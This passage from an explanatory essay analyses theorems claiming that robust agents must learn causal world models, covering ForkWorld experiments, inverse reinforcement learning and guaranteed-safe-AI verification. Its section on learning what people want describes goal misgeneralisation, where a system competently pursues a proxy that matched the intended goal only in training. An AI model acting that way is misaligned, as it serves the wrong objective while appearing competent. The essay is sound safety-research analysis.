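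They tested this in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent must reach the end of either the upper or lower arm. In one of the two environments, the "up" and "down" actions are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying one of these actions. The table gives averages over eight training runs. The third column shows how often a simple classifier could identify the environment from the network's internal state when the agent returned to the fork. The last column shows how often a second network, given the same internal state, wrongly predicted the effect of an action there. The brackets show the error from always predicting the most common result.

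| Agent | Reached the goal | Environment identified | Wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% (28%) |
| Remembers the last few steps | 88% | 97% | 33% (47%) |
| Running memory of positions | 75% | 97% | 17% (46%) |
| Running memory of positions and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% (48%) |

On the first visit to the fork, before the agents could have known which environment they were in, the classifier did no better than chance for any of them. These results fit the theorem. But the first agent's 19% success rate also reflects poor training, since always choosing the same action at the fork would have reached the goal half the time. One agent with a running memory was told which environment it was in, yet it succeeded in only 78% of cases, no more than the best agent that had to find out for itself.

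A second theorem states that, under certain conditions, the effects of actions are decodable from the agent's memory. It assumes that the memory is sufficient to predict the value of many one-step goals. Since those values are averages over the effects of actions, this assumption already contains much of the conclusion.

### Two ways to read the theorems

Richens and Everitt think their result justifies causal representation learning, since no method can give strong robustness guarantees without learning causal structure. But the theorems apply whatever the training method, so they also allow for a large network that learns this structure from varied training, without anyone drawing a graph.

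Some evidence supports this second possibility. Richens and Everitt describe a network that other researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed accordingly, even for boards outside the training distribution. However, Othello has fixed rules and its moves determine the board completely, whereas hospital records leave much about a patient undetermined.

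We can't tell from either reading which training will work. As Richens and Everitt acknowledge, rewarding a network for coping with many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but the network can't learn a model that its data don't determine. The theorems are therefore a reason to collect more varied data, but they don't settle whether developers should also build a causal graph into the network.

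### Predicting what a system will do

If safety researchers could recover an agent's causal model, they could calculate good decisions in environments where testing would be dangerous, and expect a capable agent to make similar ones. These predictions would be imprecise when options are close in value, because an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may choose any option within 0.05 of the best.

Such predictions require more than observing behaviour in familiar environments. Suppose that one program relies on the true graph, T ← Y → M, and another on the Markov equivalent graph M → Y → T. Both give the same diagnosis for every patient in hospital A. The hospital then scraps its other machines and informs both programs that every patient will have M = 1. The first program ignores the marker and bases its diagnoses on T. The second treats the marker as a cause, calculates that 90% of patients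 are now sick, and diagnoses everyone as sick. The programs now disagree about the half of patients with T = 0, and nobody could have predicted this from past diagnoses at A, however many there were.

One well-chosen test would reveal the difference, but running it requires knowing that the marker exists and being able to change it in the scans, which is easy for a stamp in the corner but hard for lung texture. The system must also behave in real use as it did in the test. For systems that work with raw data, we therefore still lack a list of the relevant variables and a reliable way to change each one in the input.

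### Learning what people want

A system's goal *generalises wrongly* if, in a new environment, the system competently pursues something that coincided with the intended goal only in training. One possible remedy is to infer from people's decisions what they care about, so that the system can pursue the same thing in new environments.

Richens and colleagues compare this task, known as *inverse reinforcement learning*, with two others. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and their own theorem derives the world model from a policy and goals.

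Suppose that doctors in hospital A treat patients with the suspicious texture, 80% of whom are sick, and don't treat the others, 20% of whom are sick. They evidently treat when the chance of disease exceeds some threshold between 20% and 80%. In hospital C, where the disease is rarer, patients with the same texture have a 31% chance of being sick. Thresholds of 25% and 50% both fit the decisions in A, but doctors in C would treat these patients under the first threshold and not under the second. Observing doctors in several environments narrows the range of possible thresholds. Richens and colleagues cite a proof that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a goal only if it has the optimal policies for multiple environments.

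Even then, preferences are hard to separate from beliefs. If a doctor in C treats patients with the texture, her threshold may be below 31%, or she may wrongly believe that the texture still means an 80% chance of disease. If she is mistaken but the software attributes her choice to a low threshold, it will learn to overtreat. Distinguishing the two explanations requires independent evidence of what she believes. If the system receives only scans, it also has to connect her goal to the right latent quantity, a step that the light tunnel experiments showed is still unreliable.

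### Guarantees that depend on a world model

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach, *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. The verifier may give a bound on the probability of harm instead of a yes-or-no answer.

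One obstacle is that capable systems may operate in environments that people don't know how to model. Richens and colleagues suggest their theorem offers a way around this, because researchers could extract a model from the system itself, and that model would improve as the system became more capable.

But the bound is weakest for rare events, which often matter most for safety. Suppose an action causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts. For an agent with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the theorem allows an error of about 0.0015, more than the probability of the accident. The agent could meet its performance guarantee without having learned that the accident is possible. Small errors also accumulate. If the model's predictions may be off by 0.001 in total probability at each step, a calculated risk of 1 in 10,000 over 100 steps guarantees only that the true risk is below about 10%.

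Richens and Everitt point out that formal definitions of harm, intent and deception rely on causal models, and argue that their theorem makes these definitions easier to apply. Under a common definition, a system harms someone if they would have been better off had it acted differently. Suppose 60% of patients recover with a drug and 40% recover without it. The share who fail to recover because of the drug could be anything from 0 to 40%, depending on how many of those who would recover without it also recover with it. The theorem recovers the effects of interventions, such as the 60% and 40% recovery rates, but these effects don't determine how many people the drug harms.

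Critics of this approach can object that a proof about a wrong model is worse than no proof, because it makes people trust a system they would otherwise have monitored. Defenders can reply that testing also relies on assumptions about new environments, which usually go unstated. A written model at least lets experts criticise each assumption. Developers can also verify the system against a range of models and have it shut down when observations fit none of them.

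The reply is persuasive for errors that can be detected in unlabelled records. In hospital B, texture and marker disagree far more often than in hospital A, which is enough reason to stop using the software. If texture and marker both reversed, however, the unlabelled records would look exactly like those from hospital A. The software would be right for only 10% of patients, and no check on texture and marker could detect this, so the hospital would have to keep confirming some diagnoses by other means.

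Guarantees for systems that work with images and text still lack a verified connection between the raw data and the variables in the world model. A proof might show that a robot never touches a person in its world model, but the robot still has to recognise a person in its camera image. The experiments by Richens, Yamin and their colleagues avoid this problem because their agents received a state number or grid position instead of an image.
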